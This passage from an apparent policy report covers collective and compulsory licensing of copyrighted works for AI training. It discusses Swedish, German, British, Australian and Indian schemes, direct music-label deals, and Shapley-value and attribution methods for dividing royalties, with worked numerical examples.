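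Merges's account also depends on users needing permission. AI developers may not need it in the United States if training is fair use, or in the EU if owners have not opted out. The collective licences now on offer in Europe are an early test of what licensing schemes owners can set up while it remains uncertain whether developers need permission.

### Sweden's licence for AI music

Stim, the Swedish society for songwriters and publishers, signed its first AI licence in September 2025 with Songfox, a Stockholm start-up that lets users generate songs. CISAC's *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence* reports that the repertoire was limited to test the system before it grows.

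Under Stim's *License for AI services*, a developer can copy songs to train one version of a model and needs a new licence for each retraining. Users of the service can generate music and may be able to release it on streaming platforms. Using the music in large advertising campaigns, films, television or radio requires separate agreements. The first version of the licence also covers the recordings, which Stim does not normally license. This was possible because the licence began with specifically consulted rights holders who own both the songs and the recordings.

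Stim has not published a price. According to *Generating Music, Paying Musicians*, the licence fee depends on factors including the number of works and the size of the developer's business, and owners also receive unspecified shares of the revenue from the model and the music it generates. No examples of payments existed when that article appeared. Stim's *Annual report 2025* gives total revenue of 3.07 billion kronor but no figure for AI.

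On 1 June 2026 Stim added AI to the rights it manages for all its members, but Stim (2026) says that each work enters an AI licence only after its creator approves it. This gives creators much more control than an ordinary blanket licence. Stim tells new members that it cannot exempt individual songs from its other licences because the administration would reduce their royalties. Work-by-work approval brings that administrative cost to the AI licence, and developers do not get songs whose creators fail to respond.

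### Germany's revenue share

GEMA, the German society, published a licensing model for generative AI in September 2024. GEMA's *Two components* sets the first component at 30 per cent of the net income from the AI service, including subscription fees, with a minimum royalty that depends on how much music the service generates. A developer with €10 million in net income from the service would owe €3 million. The second component covers later uses of the generated music, such as in a shop or on a streaming platform. GEMA wants owners to receive at least as much for these uses as they would for music made by people.

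The licence applies to services offered in Germany, wherever the developer trained the model. This addresses the problem of developers training abroad. GEMA justifies this scope by arguing that training data remain embedded in the model. A Munich court accepted a version of that argument for song lyrics in GEMA's case against OpenAI.

GEMA's figure of 30 per cent is about twice the share of streaming revenue that American songwriters and publishers receive, and it covers only the songs, not the recordings. If record companies also asked for the half or more that they get from streaming, a developer would have at most a fifth of its income left for computing, staff and profit. The figure looks more like an opening position than a price many developers would accept. German law requires collecting societies to license on reasonable terms and lets users challenge the tariff before an arbitration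 board, so GEMA may not be able to set the rate alone.

GEMA's overview of its AI work lists no licensees or payments under this licensing model. It also describes a separate dataset of recordings, offered with all the necessary rights, for tools that transcribe or analyse music but do not generate it. These tools do not compete with the songs they are trained on, so rights owners have less reason to hold out for a high price.

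### Britain's licence for text

The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA), which licenses photocopying and scanning in British schools and businesses, has developed a similar licence for books, journals and magazines. CLA's *AI Training Licensing for Businesses* offers permission for training, fine-tuning and looking up documents while answering questions, along with an indemnity against third-party claims. Developers have to enquire about the price.

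The agency planned to launch the licence in the third quarter of 2025. Tobitt (2026) reported in *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms* that publishers could not start opting in until March 2026, when the agency had built a store of content and was in early discussions with AI companies. Wiggin's *AI and Publishing* explains that publishers choose the content and the permitted uses, so one might allow lookups but not training. Many newspapers license their work through a different body, which was considering its own scheme.

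In autumn 2026, Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS), which leads the project, still described collective licensing as "a possible route" in its *IPG Autumn Conference 2026*. ALCS, the writers' society that helped to develop the scheme, paid £12.4 million to 31,569 members that September, an average of £393. Its *September 2026 distribution* (2026) names school and business copying licences as the largest sources and does not mention income from AI training.

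ASCAP took seven years to pay anyone, so the lack of payments after one or two years is weak evidence that these licences will fail. A more serious problem is that the licences appeal to developers only if they cover most of what a developer needs. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* argues that small creators often do not know about such schemes or lack the time to join, which leaves some works unlicensed and the developer without legal protection for using them. Societies also have less bargaining power if the largest developers can license directly from the largest owners.

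### Direct deals in music

The largest record companies have mostly negotiated for themselves. Universal settled its lawsuit against Udio, a music generator, and licensed a paid service on which subscribers can remix its artists' recordings. *Universal Music Group and music generator Udio struck a deal* reports that the financial terms are undisclosed. Warner settled with both Udio and its larger rival Suno in November 2025 and licensed its music to them. These deals partly fit Merges's theory, because the developers bargained after owners sued to enforce their exclusive rights. But the contracts are private, and the record companies have no duty to offer smaller developers the same terms.

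One contract with a major company can cover a lot of music. Universal's August 2026 licence to Hook, a remixing app, draws on a catalogue of more than three million recordings and four million compositions, according to ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Partners with AI-Powered Remix App Hook* (2026). Artists and owners can set permissions for individual songs and features. Hook only alters existing recordings, so it can identify which song each user has chosen and count uses as usual.

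Independent musicians have started to get offers to license their music for AI training through their distributors, the companies that deliver their music to streaming services. The distributor LANDR runs an opt-in programme that licenses music to AI companies, and in 2026 it announced first payouts and $1 million in advances. In November, the AI company Sonilo agreed a training licence with the distributor Symphonic, but Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026) says questions remain about royalties and consent. Distributors already have the recordings, the owners' bank details and a contract with each musician, so they can do much of a collecting society's work without a new institution.

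The amount that reaches artists is harder to establish, and Manatt's *What UMG's AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists* lists it among the open questions about Universal's deals. A collecting society divides its income by published rules, but under a direct deal the artist's share depends on a recording contract that may predate generative AI.

### Dividing money when nobody can count uses

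The simplest rule gives every work an equal share, and Stim divides its training fees this way. The rule is cheap to administer and needs no information about the model, but anyone could exploit it by adding machine-made tracks. The French streaming service Deezer says it receives about 90,000 fully machine-made songs a day, roughly half of all new uploads, as Stenlund (2026) reports in *Skivbranschen tvingas närma sig AI-musik*. Stim's repertoire is small and selected, which protects it from this problem for now.

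A society could also use a proxy, such as how often people stream each original song. Streaming logs already exist, and stream counts are harder to inflate than upload counts. But the society would then be paying for popularity, and a model may learn more about drumming from obscure practice recordings than from a hit.

Stim wants to use income from generated music to pay the rightsholders of the works that influenced each output, an approach called attribution. Defining a work's influence by what would have happened without it fails when works resemble each other. If a model trained on two nearly identical ballads, removing either one would change almost nothing, so both would appear to have almost no influence.

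The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, deals with this by considering every order in which the works could be added. Each work receives the average of what it adds across those orders.

Suppose a model is trained on two similar ballads, A and B, and a dance track, C. The model would earn $60 if trained on only A or only B, and $20 if trained on only C. It would earn $70 with A and B, $90 with A and C, $80 with B and C, and $100 with all three.

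| Order of adding | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | $60 | $10 | $30 |
| A, C, B | $60 | $10 | $30 |
| B, A, C | $10 | $60 | $30 |
| B, C, A | $20 | $60 | $20 |
| C, A, B | $70 | $10 | $20 |
| C, B, A | $20 | $60 | $20 |
| **Shapley value** | **$40** | **$35** | **$25** |

The shares add up to the full $100. If each owner received only the value the model would lose without their work, A would get $20, B $10 and C $30. This would leave $40 undistributed and give the dance track the largest payment.

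Owners can still abuse the Shapley value by registering duplicates to raise their payments. Suppose two identical songs are together worth $60, so that each owner gets $30. If one owner registers a second copy, each of the three copies gets $20, and that owner collects $40. To prevent this, a society would have to find duplicates before calculating payments.

The exact calculation also quickly becomes infeasible as works are added, because it requires knowing what a model trained on each possible combination of them would earn. Three works have eight combinations, counting the empty one, and twenty have more than a million. Any real system has to estimate the values without training a model on every combination.

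### How well attribution works

Researchers test attribution methods by removing some training data, retraining the model and checking whether the method predicted the change. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) note in *MAGIC* that existing methods' predictions often correlate only weakly with the real effects on large neural networks. Their own method predicted the effects almost perfectly, but these results came from small models and fine-tuning runs, and the method has to work backwards through training for each output it explains.

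Other methods need less computation. *What Is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe and colleagues, 2024) reports a method that processes data up to 6,500 times as fast as an earlier one, on a language model with eight billion parameters. The test searched a dataset of one billion tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of what that model had been trained on. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimates Shapley values while the model trains, with little extra computation. But the outputs to be explained must be available before training starts, so the method is better suited to dividing a training fee than to dividing income from songs that users generate later.

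Searching for similar passages or melodies takes even less computation, but the works most similar to an output may not be the ones that most influenced it. Chang and colleagues (2024) at Google traced facts that a language model had learned back to its training text of 160 billion tokens. An ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated a fact, while their attribution method was better at finding passages that affected the model's answer. A royalty based on resemblance could therefore pay the owner of a song that the model barely learned from. Owners might still prefer it, since a generated song that resembles theirs is the one most likely to take their listeners.

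The cost of attributing each song matters because each generated song earns little. If a subscriber pays $10 a month and generates 500 songs, each brings in two cents, and a 30 per cent royalty is 0.6 cents. A society that spent at most 5 per cent of royalties on attribution could spend 0.03 cents per song if it traced every song, or 30 cents per song if it traced a random one in a thousand. Sampling, which societies already use for radio, would make better methods affordable, but not a method that has to work back through the training of a large model for each song.

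Stim requires licensees to use an approved attribution provider and names Sureel, a start-up whose software has to be part of the model's training. Developers whose existing models were trained without it, such as Suno and Udio, would have to retrain them to use the licence. Stim calls attribution "relatively new and untested" and asks for monthly analyses to evaluate the technology. Where the results are unreliable, it relies instead on how the works were used in training. In Canada, the society SOCAN approved another provider, Musical AI, in July 2026, with payments to follow "eventually", according to Hypebot's headline.

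Making attribution independent may be as hard as making it accurate. Stim's launch statement promised neutral, third-party attribution, but Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI* reports that Warner bought Sureel in June 2026. Warner, one of the three largest record companies, now owns the software that would help decide how much its competitors earn.

The law firm Venable (2026) argues that attribution need only be "fit-for-purpose", not certain. Radio sampling shows that owners can tolerate considerable error. But a radio sample estimates a number of plays that someone could in principle count, and a bigger sample makes the estimate more accurate. Attribution methods can disagree because they measure different things, and more computation will not settle which of those things owners should be paid for.

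## Extended collective licences and Australia's 2026 proposals

A collecting society can normally license only its members' works, so a developer that signs with every society still lacks permission from owners who never joined one. Under an extended collective licence, the society and the user negotiate terms as usual, and the law then applies those terms to owners outside the society unless they opt out. The Nordic countries introduced these licences in 1960 and 1961, at first for broadcasting. The Australian government is now considering a version for AI training.

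### How the extension works

Screenrights' *Submission responding to the Copyright and AI Consultation Paper* (2025) draws on Nordic and British law to describe how an extended collective licence for AI could work. Screenrights collects royalties for film and television makers in Australia and might run such a licence itself.

1. A developer or a society identifies a use that needs a large number of works, such as training a model on television documentaries.
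2. A society shows that it represents many of the people who own such works. In Sweden the representation must be "substantial".
3. The society asks its members. British law requires the informed consent of a substantial proportion of them.
4. A public authority checks the society's membership and governance, and authorises it to license non-members' works for this use.
5. The society advertises the proposed licence. Any owner, member or not, can exclude some or all of their works.
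6. The society and the developer negotiate the price and conditions.
7. The society collects the fee and must treat members and non-members equally when it pays out. Non-members who have not opted out cannot sue over uses that the licence covers.

Equal treatment stops members from keeping the outsiders' share, although the society still has to find the outsiders to pay them.

Step 6 is the main difference from a compulsory licence. Under Australia's existing compulsory licences, a user can start before anyone has agreed a price, if it promises to pay whatever amount the parties later agree on or the Copyright Tribunal sets. Under an extended licence, the developer has to wait for an agreement, so the society can hold out for better terms.

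### What happens when owners do nothing

Screenrights surveyed its members about licensing to AI developers. Of those who responded, 35.8 per cent would refuse altogether. The other 64.2 per cent were willing or at least not opposed, but 82.3 per cent of them could not arrange a licence themselves or were unsure whether they could. That is about 53 of every 100 respondents, and only 11 were both open to a licence and confident they could arrange one. The survey covered one society's members, so the figures may not hold for other creators.

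Voluntary collective licences should help those 53, but Screenrights finds them very hard to conclude in film, mostly because owners do not reply. Suppose, for example, that 2,000 small producers each own works worth $2,000 to a developer, and that running a licence costs $1 million. As in the survey, about 64 per cent (1,280) would accept a licence and 720 would refuse. But only one in four producers in each group answers letters about the licence.

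| | Voluntary licence (owners must join) | Extended licence (owners must opt out) |
|---|---|---|
| Willing producers covered | 320 | 1,280 |
| Unwilling producers covered | 0 | 540 |
| Licence fee | $640,000 | $3,640,000 |
| Left after costs | Nothing (a loss of $360,000) | $2,640,000 |

The voluntary licence fails although most producers want it. The extended licence pays each producer about $1,450, but it covers 540 who would have refused if they had dealt with the letter. The case for extension therefore depends on how easily owners can learn about the licence and opt out.

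Some Nordic rules reduce the number of unwilling owners whom extended licences cover. In Sweden and Norway, some licences do not extend to an owner if the collecting society has a special reason to assume that the owner opposes the use. Screenrights thinks a public declaration never to license to AI would count as such a reason. Norway's rule for making films available also excludes works for which the user already has a direct agreement with the author.

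### Broadcasting and libraries

Broadcasters had much the same problem as AI developers have now. They used too many poems and songs to trace every author in time, and many authors were foreigners or did not belong to a collecting society. With the extension, a broadcaster could sign with the main societies and use non-members' works on the same terms. Nordic lawmakers later applied the model to photocopying in schools and to cable television.

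Norway's National Library used an extended collective licence to put books online. Its agreement with Kopinor, the society for Norwegian authors and publishers, lets anyone with a Norwegian internet address read roughly 250,000 books published in Norway up to 2000. The library pays a yearly fee per page, and authors and publishers can withdraw their books. Most of the titles were out of print, so putting them online displaced few sales.

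Both uses had conditions that AI training lacks. Most Nordic authors already belonged to strong collecting societies. The users were a few national institutions that had to deal with those societies year after year and could not move abroad. Broadcasters also kept logs of what they used, and the books on the library's site competed with few new ones.

Passing a law is not enough to get a working licence. Britain has allowed extended licences in any field since 2014, and Screenrights recommends the British law as a model for Australia. But in the first years only the Copyright Licensing Agency applied for a licence, and it withdrew its application.

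### Article 12 and the Spanish decree

In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a French scheme that let a society license out-of-print books unless their authors objected. The court held that authors may consent by staying silent only if they have actually been told about the planned use, and the French scheme did not ensure that each author had been told.

Article 12 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive gave extended licences a firmer legal basis by letting member states allow them in well-defined areas where getting permission from each owner is typically so "onerous and impractical" that licensing is unlikely. The collecting society must be sufficiently representative, publicise the licence in advance, treat all owners equally and let them opt out easily at any time.

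Spain was the first EU country to try extended collective licensing for generative AI. In November 2024 its government published a draft decree that would have let collecting societies license works for training on behalf of non-members. Authors' organisations strongly opposed it, and the government withdrew it two months later. Many authors did not want a society they had never joined to approve a use that might replace their work. The risk to authors was greater than in Norway, where a library put their old books online.

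The draft would also have required developers to "cease using" a work within ten working days of an opt-out. Wolters Kluwer points out that it did not explain how this would work for models already on the market. Deleting a file from a dataset is easy, but removing its influence from a finished model may require retraining. Applying opt-outs only to future training would be more workable, although an owner who learned of the licence late would then have no remedy against existing models.

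Wolters Kluwer considers extended licensing potentially the most balanced of the collective models, and collecting societies preferred it when the EU Council asked for views. But its analysis finds problems that better national drafting would not solve. A licence under Article 12 is valid only in the country that adopts it, so a developer working across the EU would need up to 27 licences. A licence that covered only copying would also leave the developer liable if the model repeated a protected passage, while a broader one would take more control from copyright owners.

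The most serious problem is that national law cannot override the EU's exception for text and data mining, so an extended licence could charge only for works whose owners have opted out of that exception. An owner who wants payment would have to opt out of the exception and stay in the licence, and an owner who wants to refuse training would have to opt out of both. An owner who does nothing gets no money, although paying such owners is the main purpose of extending a licence. Australia has no such exception, so an extended licence there could pay owners who do nothing.

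### From a refusal to a leak

In August 2025 Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, put forward a text and data mining exception as one of three options for copyright and AI. Musicians, writers and publishers objected. On 26 October, in *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland ruled out an exception that would let developers use creators' works "for free and without permission".

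This left open the possibility of paid use. The government asked its copyright and AI reference group, which includes technology companies, artists' organisations and collecting societies, whether to keep voluntary licensing or create a paid collective licence. Milicevic and Giles (2025) note in *Copyright and AI* that Australia already has compulsory licences for uses such as copying in schools and retransmitting television. Screenrights administers some of these but preferred an extended collective licence for AI, arguing that developers were already signing some deals and that a commercial use did not justify removing copyright owners' right to refuse.

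The technology industry did not ask for a compulsory licence either. AIIA (2025), which represents Australian technology companies, argued that voluntary licensing was working and growing, and that the government should signal that it would rely on such licensing. But by July 2026 the AI sector was promoting an "AI Training Permit" and a public benefit fund for Australian creators, according to IMPF's *International and Australian Rightsholder Letter to Prime Minister* (2026). *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (So, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted to be able to train legally in Australia before its stock exchange listing.

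In mid-July the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, appeared to reject such plans. He said in a speech that no company should use Australian work to train AI without the artist's control, including control over "the price and value of their work", and that anything less was theft (AdNews, *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives*, 2026). Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI* adds that the government planned to introduce legislation in early 2027. Bell (2026), a Melbourne lawyer, understood the plan as an express ban on training on Australian works without authorisation.

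Two months later, on 15 September, independent senator David Pocock tabled screenshots of a confidential consultation document titled "AI on Australian Terms". Its principles include compensation, control and certainty, but both its options would let developers train on works whose owners had not "digitally protected" them. The details come from Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026).

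### The two options

Under one option, a developer that had made financial deals with enough rights companies could train on any unprotected Australian material. The effect on owners outside those deals depends on how the law defines "enough". If the law required ten deals and forty publishers could qualify, a developer could turn down a publisher that wanted a higher price, sign with ten others, and still use that publisher's unprotected articles. This is what rights holders mean by lost bargaining power. The publisher could still refuse to license its protected articles, so its position would depend on whether the protection worked.

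Australia has tried something similar with news. Its 2021 News Media Bargaining Code lets the government force large platforms into arbitration with publishers, but a platform can avoid this by making enough deals first. Google and Meta signed many deals, though Meta refused to make them with the public broadcaster SBS and The Conversation, a site for articles by academics. In 2024, Meta announced that it would not renew its existing deals. Publishers left without a deal kept their full copyright under the code, but under the AI option they would also lose the right to refuse training on anything they had not protected.

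The other option is an extended collective licence. Developers would be expected to sign with collecting societies and other rights holders' organisations, which would also grant access to the works of non-members in the same industry. Owners would have more bargaining power if, as Screenrights recommends, developers could not start using works until they had agreed terms with the society.

The method of opting out differs from the one Screenrights describes, in which an owner tells the society to exclude a work and the exclusion can apply to every copy. Digital protection, like the EU's opt-out notices, does not cover copies that other people have posted. It also works only if crawlers (programs that collect web pages) obey it, and Wolters Kluwer cites studies finding that many ignore the usual signals. The government could fix much of this by letting owners register their exclusions with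 the society.

The government's 2025 options paper, which Screenrights quotes, raised a different problem with opt-outs. If the owners of the most useful works leave, the remaining works may bring in less than the licence costs to run. In the example with 2,000 producers, the licence would make a loss if those who stayed owned works worth less than $550 each on average. Screenrights replies that this would be the market working correctly, since owners may have good reasons to refuse. That outcome is fair to the owners who leave, but the small producers who stay would still get nothing.

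### Certainty and investment

AI companies say they cannot train in Australia without legal certainty. OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, reportedly said in September that the company "isn't ready" to discuss local training until Australia resolves the copyright barriers. *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia*, an article in The Strategist, a defence think tank's website, argues that Australia is attracting only the use of finished models, and that developers could take training to countries such as Canada or Japan. It also predicts that a training scheme would pay more money to more creators than direct deals would.

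Rights holders reply that developers can get certainty by buying a licence. According to APRA AMCOS, the Australian society for songwriters and publishers, no major AI platform had asked to license copyright material in Australia in four years. "Tell us what you need and we'll negotiate a price," its chief executive, Dean Ormston, told AI companies. In a speech to Parliament, *adjournment debate on ai and the future of the arts*, Scamps cites the record industry association's response to the claim that nobody can train AI in Australia while making deals with rights holders. The association called the claim nonsense and pointed to licensing agreements in other countries.

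Those agreements mostly cover large catalogues, not works held by scattered owners. Still, some investment is coming without a change in the law. In September, Anthropic signed its first Australian data centre deal, for part of a proposed $32 billion site that still needed council approval. Unless the law changes, the company is expected to run finished models there, not train them.

The strongest argument for a new scheme is that Australian creators currently earn little from their right to refuse, because Australian copyright law covers only copying in Australia and developers train elsewhere. But a scheme limited to training in Australia would also raise little money unless developers came to train there. A duty to pay tied to selling AI services in Australia, like the one in GEMA's German licence, would avoid this problem, but developers would have less reason to welcome it.

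A scheme meant to attract investment in AI training would also have to cover foreign works, because no developer would build a large model on Australian material alone. IMPF's letter says the proposed permit would cover the world's copyright works, while the fund would compensate Australian creatives. Foreign owners therefore have good reason to be involved in the dispute.

### Objections from treaties and the constitution

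In October 2026 dozens of rights holders' organisations from around the world wrote to the Prime Minister. Their letter, published by News/Media Alliance (2026), argued that the proposals would reverse the default by letting developers take works without asking, and would destroy the growing market for voluntary licences. ArtsHub's *An opt‑out system for AI companies to access creative works doesn’t gel* (2026) objects that owners would have to act to keep rights they already have. This is the argument that an opt-out is a formality of the kind the Berne Convention forbids.

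The objection is weaker against a well-run extended licence than against an ordinary exception with an opt-out, because owners who do nothing are still owed a payment. The Nordic countries have also used such licences for over sixty years while belonging to the Berne Convention. The objection is stronger against the option based on deals, because an owner who neither signs a deal nor protects the work may get nothing.

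The three-step test is another obstacle. Wolters Kluwer argues that a compulsory licence for training narrow enough to pass the test would probably give developers too little certainty, while a broad one would have difficulty passing. The option based on deals has a similar problem, since it lets developers use works without their owners' agreement. The copyright scholar Martin Senftleben, whom Wolters Kluwer cites, thinks that even a broad exception may avoid unreasonable harm to owners if it combines adequate payment with an opt-out. His argument would help the government only if the payment reached everyone whose work developers used.

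The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), which represents creative industries, adds that a fund for Australians only would break the free trade agreement with the United States, which requires Australia to treat American copyright owners no worse than its own. Australia already pays only its own authors and publishers for library lending, but does so outside copyright law. A fund that developers pay into in return for permission to copy would be harder to separate from copyright. The coalition also warns that foreign markets such as the EU might ban imports of models trained under the scheme. This seems exaggerated for the EU, which has its own opt-out exception.

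Rod Sims, a former head of Australia's competition regulator who helped design the news bargaining code, wants developers to negotiate licences or face the courts, and warns of a constitutional challenge to the proposed reforms, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026). The challenge would probably rely on the constitutional clause that lets Parliament acquire property only on just terms.

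In 2012 record companies used that clause to challenge a cap on the royalties that radio stations pay for recordings, set at 1 per cent of a commercial station's revenue. The High Court upheld the cap, largely because the rights had been subject to it since the 1968 Copyright Act created them. Copyright in existing novels and songs has no such limit for AI training, so the ruling may not protect a new one. A compensation fund could also be struck down if a copyright statute imposes a tax to finance it. In 1993 the court struck down a levy on blank tapes, meant to compensate for home copying, because it was a tax and Parliament had put it in a copyright statute. Parliament could avoid this problem by imposing the levy in a separate tax law.

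Screenrights objects that some Australian films and recordings contain the traditional knowledge of Indigenous communities, which may oppose AI training even if the copyright owner does not. A compulsory licence would override their opposition. An opt-out helps only if the person entitled to opt out consults the community, so an extended licence might need to exclude this material from the start.

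### Recommendation 31

On 24 November 2026 a parliamentary committee on AI published its final report, with more than 40 recommendations. Recommendation 31 asks the government to make it "easier and fairer" for creators and rights holders to be paid by companies that train large language models in Australia, with strong penalties for those that do not comply. Related recommendations call for developers to disclose their training data. *AI is learning from creators' work* (Bansal, 2026) observes that the committee did not explain how the payment would work, and that it wanted both to strengthen copyright and to attract AI investors to Australia.

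The opposition Coalition agreed with the committee's support for a new payment route, according to Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026). In September the Coalition's legal affairs spokeswoman, Michaelia Cash, had called the leaked options "a text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted on". The positions are compatible because the recommendation does not commit anyone to an opt-out. Music organisations still opposed changing the law, but APRA AMCOS welcomed the committee's finding that creators must keep control of their work in *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* (2026).

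In October the University of New South Wales publicised Copyright Plus, a framework that aims to give creators a fairer deal "without turning back the clock on AI" (UNSW, *Copyright Plus proposes a fairer deal for creators*, 2026). *Urgent calls from creatives for AI protection under copyright* (McNamara, 2026) reports that the journalists' and performers' union wants an inalienable right to payment that would cover digital and AI uses. Because creators could not sign away this right, it would help those who no longer own their copyright, much as SoundExchange's direct payments help musicians.

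A court case could change the negotiations before Parliament acts. On 20 November the law firm Shine Lawyers began investigating a possible class action against developers including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. Bansal notes that the claimants would have to argue that developers needed consent, whereas a payment scheme would let developers train for a price. If the copying happened overseas, the claimants may struggle to show that Australian law applied to it. The government is still consulting on its plans and expects draft legislation in early 2027.

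## India's proposed mandatory licence for AI training

In December 2025 a committee of India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) proposed a licence that would let developers train generative AI on any copyrighted work they can lawfully access. Under the plan, set out in DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), owners would have a right to payment but could not refuse, whereas both of Australia's leaked options would let owners keep at least some works out of training. The committee members from Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented.

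### How the licence would work

A developer would first need lawful access to a work. Mondaq, a legal news site, lists purchased books, subscribed databases and publicly available materials as examples. The licence would not cover books from a pirate library, like those that led to Anthropic's settlement. A newspaper could still put its articles behind a paywall. But if an ordinary subscription counts as lawful access, a developer could pay $100 for a year's subscription and train on a million archived articles, and the newspaper's only further income from that developer would be the royalty.

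The developer could then train without asking anyone or paying in advance. It would have to file a detailed summary of its training data, including its types and sources, according to Digital Watch's *India moves toward mandatory AI royalty regime*. The European Commission's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025) explains that the developer would owe royalties only once it commercialised the model, at a fixed percentage of global gross revenue. A university or a start-up without sales would owe nothing. A large company that gave its model away to attract customers to its cloud service might also owe very little.

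A government-appointed committee would set the percentage. LatestLY, a news site, reports that the committee would include legal, economic and technical experts, along with representatives of the AI industry and the collecting body, and would review the percentage every three years. Either side could challenge it in court. Companies that already earn money from trained models would also owe royalties for past training.

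The royalties would go to a new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT). Rights holders would create it, and the government would designate it by law. Its members would be collecting societies, one for each class of works. CRCAT would divide the royalties among the classes according to how heavily developers used each, and the societies would pay the rights holders. Rights holders who do not belong to a society could also claim royalties, but only for works they had registered.

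When the committee wrote, India's four registered copyright societies covered sound recordings, films, songs and scripts. None covered news articles, photographs, software or most books, which make up much of what language and image models learn from. CRCAT would therefore need new member societies before it could pay out much of its money.

### Why the committee rejected the alternatives

Most of the technology companies and associations the committee consulted wanted a free exception for AI training, and a few would have accepted an opt-out. The content industry unanimously wanted voluntary licensing. The committee's majority rejected all three approaches.

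It argued that a free exception would leave creators powerless to seek payment, and that if fewer people could make a living from creative work, developers would eventually have to train models on the output of other models. The paper also records an economic argument for free use, that owners made their works for other markets and a training fee would therefore be a windfall that produces no additional works. A study for the record industry disputes this, arguing that generated music competes with the musicians it learned from and that developers need a continuing supply of new material. This reply concerns future works, and the windfall argument is strongest for existing ones.

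The committee's main concern about opt-outs was small creators. Many would not know that they had to opt out, and those who did could not check whether developers had complied. Opt-out notices also do not protect copies that circulate without them. Requiring developers to disclose everything they trained on would help owners check, but the committee thought this could be too burdensome. It also worried that widespread opt-outs would leave models with poorer and less representative data.

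The committee rejected voluntary licensing mainly because of transaction costs. It estimated that online content might have a billion owners. It also cited a projection of 175 zettabytes of data on the internet by 2025, but that figure covers all the data that people and machines create or copy in a year, including security camera footage, so it is a poor guide to the number of works. Still, even ten million owners would be too many to negotiate with separately.

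Voluntary licensing would also favour companies that have already collected their data, because only newcomers would have to buy licences. The best argument for back payments is that without them, a company that trained for free would keep its advantage over rivals that pay.

The committee thought that widening fair dealing, India's narrower counterpart to fair use, would not give developers enough certainty, because they would still have to prove in each case that their copying was fair. It also considered extended collective licences, but the majority found them unsuitable in their usual form.

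### What one work would earn

The committee left the royalty rate to be set later, so these figures are only an illustration. If the developers covered by the licence earn $10 billion a year worldwide and the rate is 1 per cent, CRCAT collects $100 million a year. Suppose running the system costs $5 million a year plus 50 cents for each registered work, somewhat less than the 76 cents per song it costs to run the American collective for streaming royalties. Each registered work receives an equal share of the rest.

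| Registered works | Running costs | Left to distribute | Payment per work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $5.05 million | $94.95 million | $949.50 |
| 1 million | $5.5 million | $94.5 million | $94.50 |
| 10 million | $10 million | $90 million | $9.00 |
| 100 million | $55 million | $45 million | $0.45 |
| 190 million | $100 million | Nothing | Nothing |

With ten times as many works, each earns about a tenth as much at first, but the payment falls faster once administration takes a large share of the money. One big picture library could register more than 100 million images. CRCAT could save money by paying owners for whole catalogues. If 500,000 owners held the ten million works in the third row, they would receive $180 each on average. Raising the rate to 2 per cent would also increase payments, to $19 for each of the ten million works.

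Dividing the money among classes would make the payments less equal. If CRCAT assigned 60 per cent of the $90 million to text, with nine million registered works, and 10 per cent to songs, with 100,000, each text would earn $6 and each song $90. A song would earn 15 times as much as an article because far fewer songs had been registered, even if the model had learned more from the article. Registered owners would benefit when others failed to register, as with the American collective's unclaimed money.

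Registration would be especially hard for some of the people the committee wanted to help. The paper cites an estimate that India's informal music industry employs over 14 million people, and it gives the example of folk songs that families pass down orally. Many of these songs have no identifiable author or are too old for copyright, so nobody could register them.

### Nasscom's alternative

In August 2025 Nasscom proposed an exception for text and data mining that would cover both commercial and non-commercial training. Owners could opt their works out with a machine-readable notice where the content appears if it is freely accessible online, or through contract terms if it is behind a paywall or login. The exception would still protect a developer who did not know that a source was infringing. For sources with a higher risk of unlawful access, the developer would also need to have had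 no reasonable grounds for suspicion.

Nasscom argued that copyright exists to stop unfair copying and sharing of original expression, while training makes only incidental, computational use of works. The majority replied that owners who failed to opt out would be paid nothing under Nasscom's plan, and that most of them would be small creators.

That reply is persuasive, but the majority's own plan has a similar weakness. A poet who has never heard of opt-out notices may not have heard of CRCAT either, and would then receive no royalty. The plans differ more for creators who know their options, because Nasscom's would let them refuse and negotiate a price, while the majority's would pay them whatever the official rate produces.

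### Creators' loss of consent

*Comments on DPIIT Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)*, by the Indian digital rights group SFLC.in, objects that creators would have to take part in AI training without any way to opt in or out. It adds that the licence ignores share-alike terms, so a programmer who had chosen them would get a royalty instead, and the developer could keep its model closed. *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments*, a critique from the Indian law blog SpicyIP, raises the same problem for Creative Commons licences and predicts lawsuits over the royalty rates.

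The Copyright Alliance argued in its submission that compulsory licences "severely devalue copyrighted works". It also accused the committee of overlooking much of the emerging licensing market and imposing one scheme on very different industries. A news agency whose reports lose most of their value within a day, for example, has different interests from a novelist's heirs.

The committee responds that a right to refuse mostly benefits large companies, and that asking everyone for consent is impractical. But CRCAT would need a database of works before it could pay anyone, and owners could record refusals in it as easily as claims. Developers would have to check their data against the database, which is difficult for copies without titles or names but much cheaper than negotiating with each owner.

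Possible gaps in the data are a better reason to deny owners an opt-out. If a third of owners refused, as in Screenrights' Australian survey, it would matter little for English, but it could seriously limit a model for an Indian language with few digitised books. But the compulsory licence would stop authors in that language from using their strong bargaining position to get a good price.

### Paying on worldwide revenue

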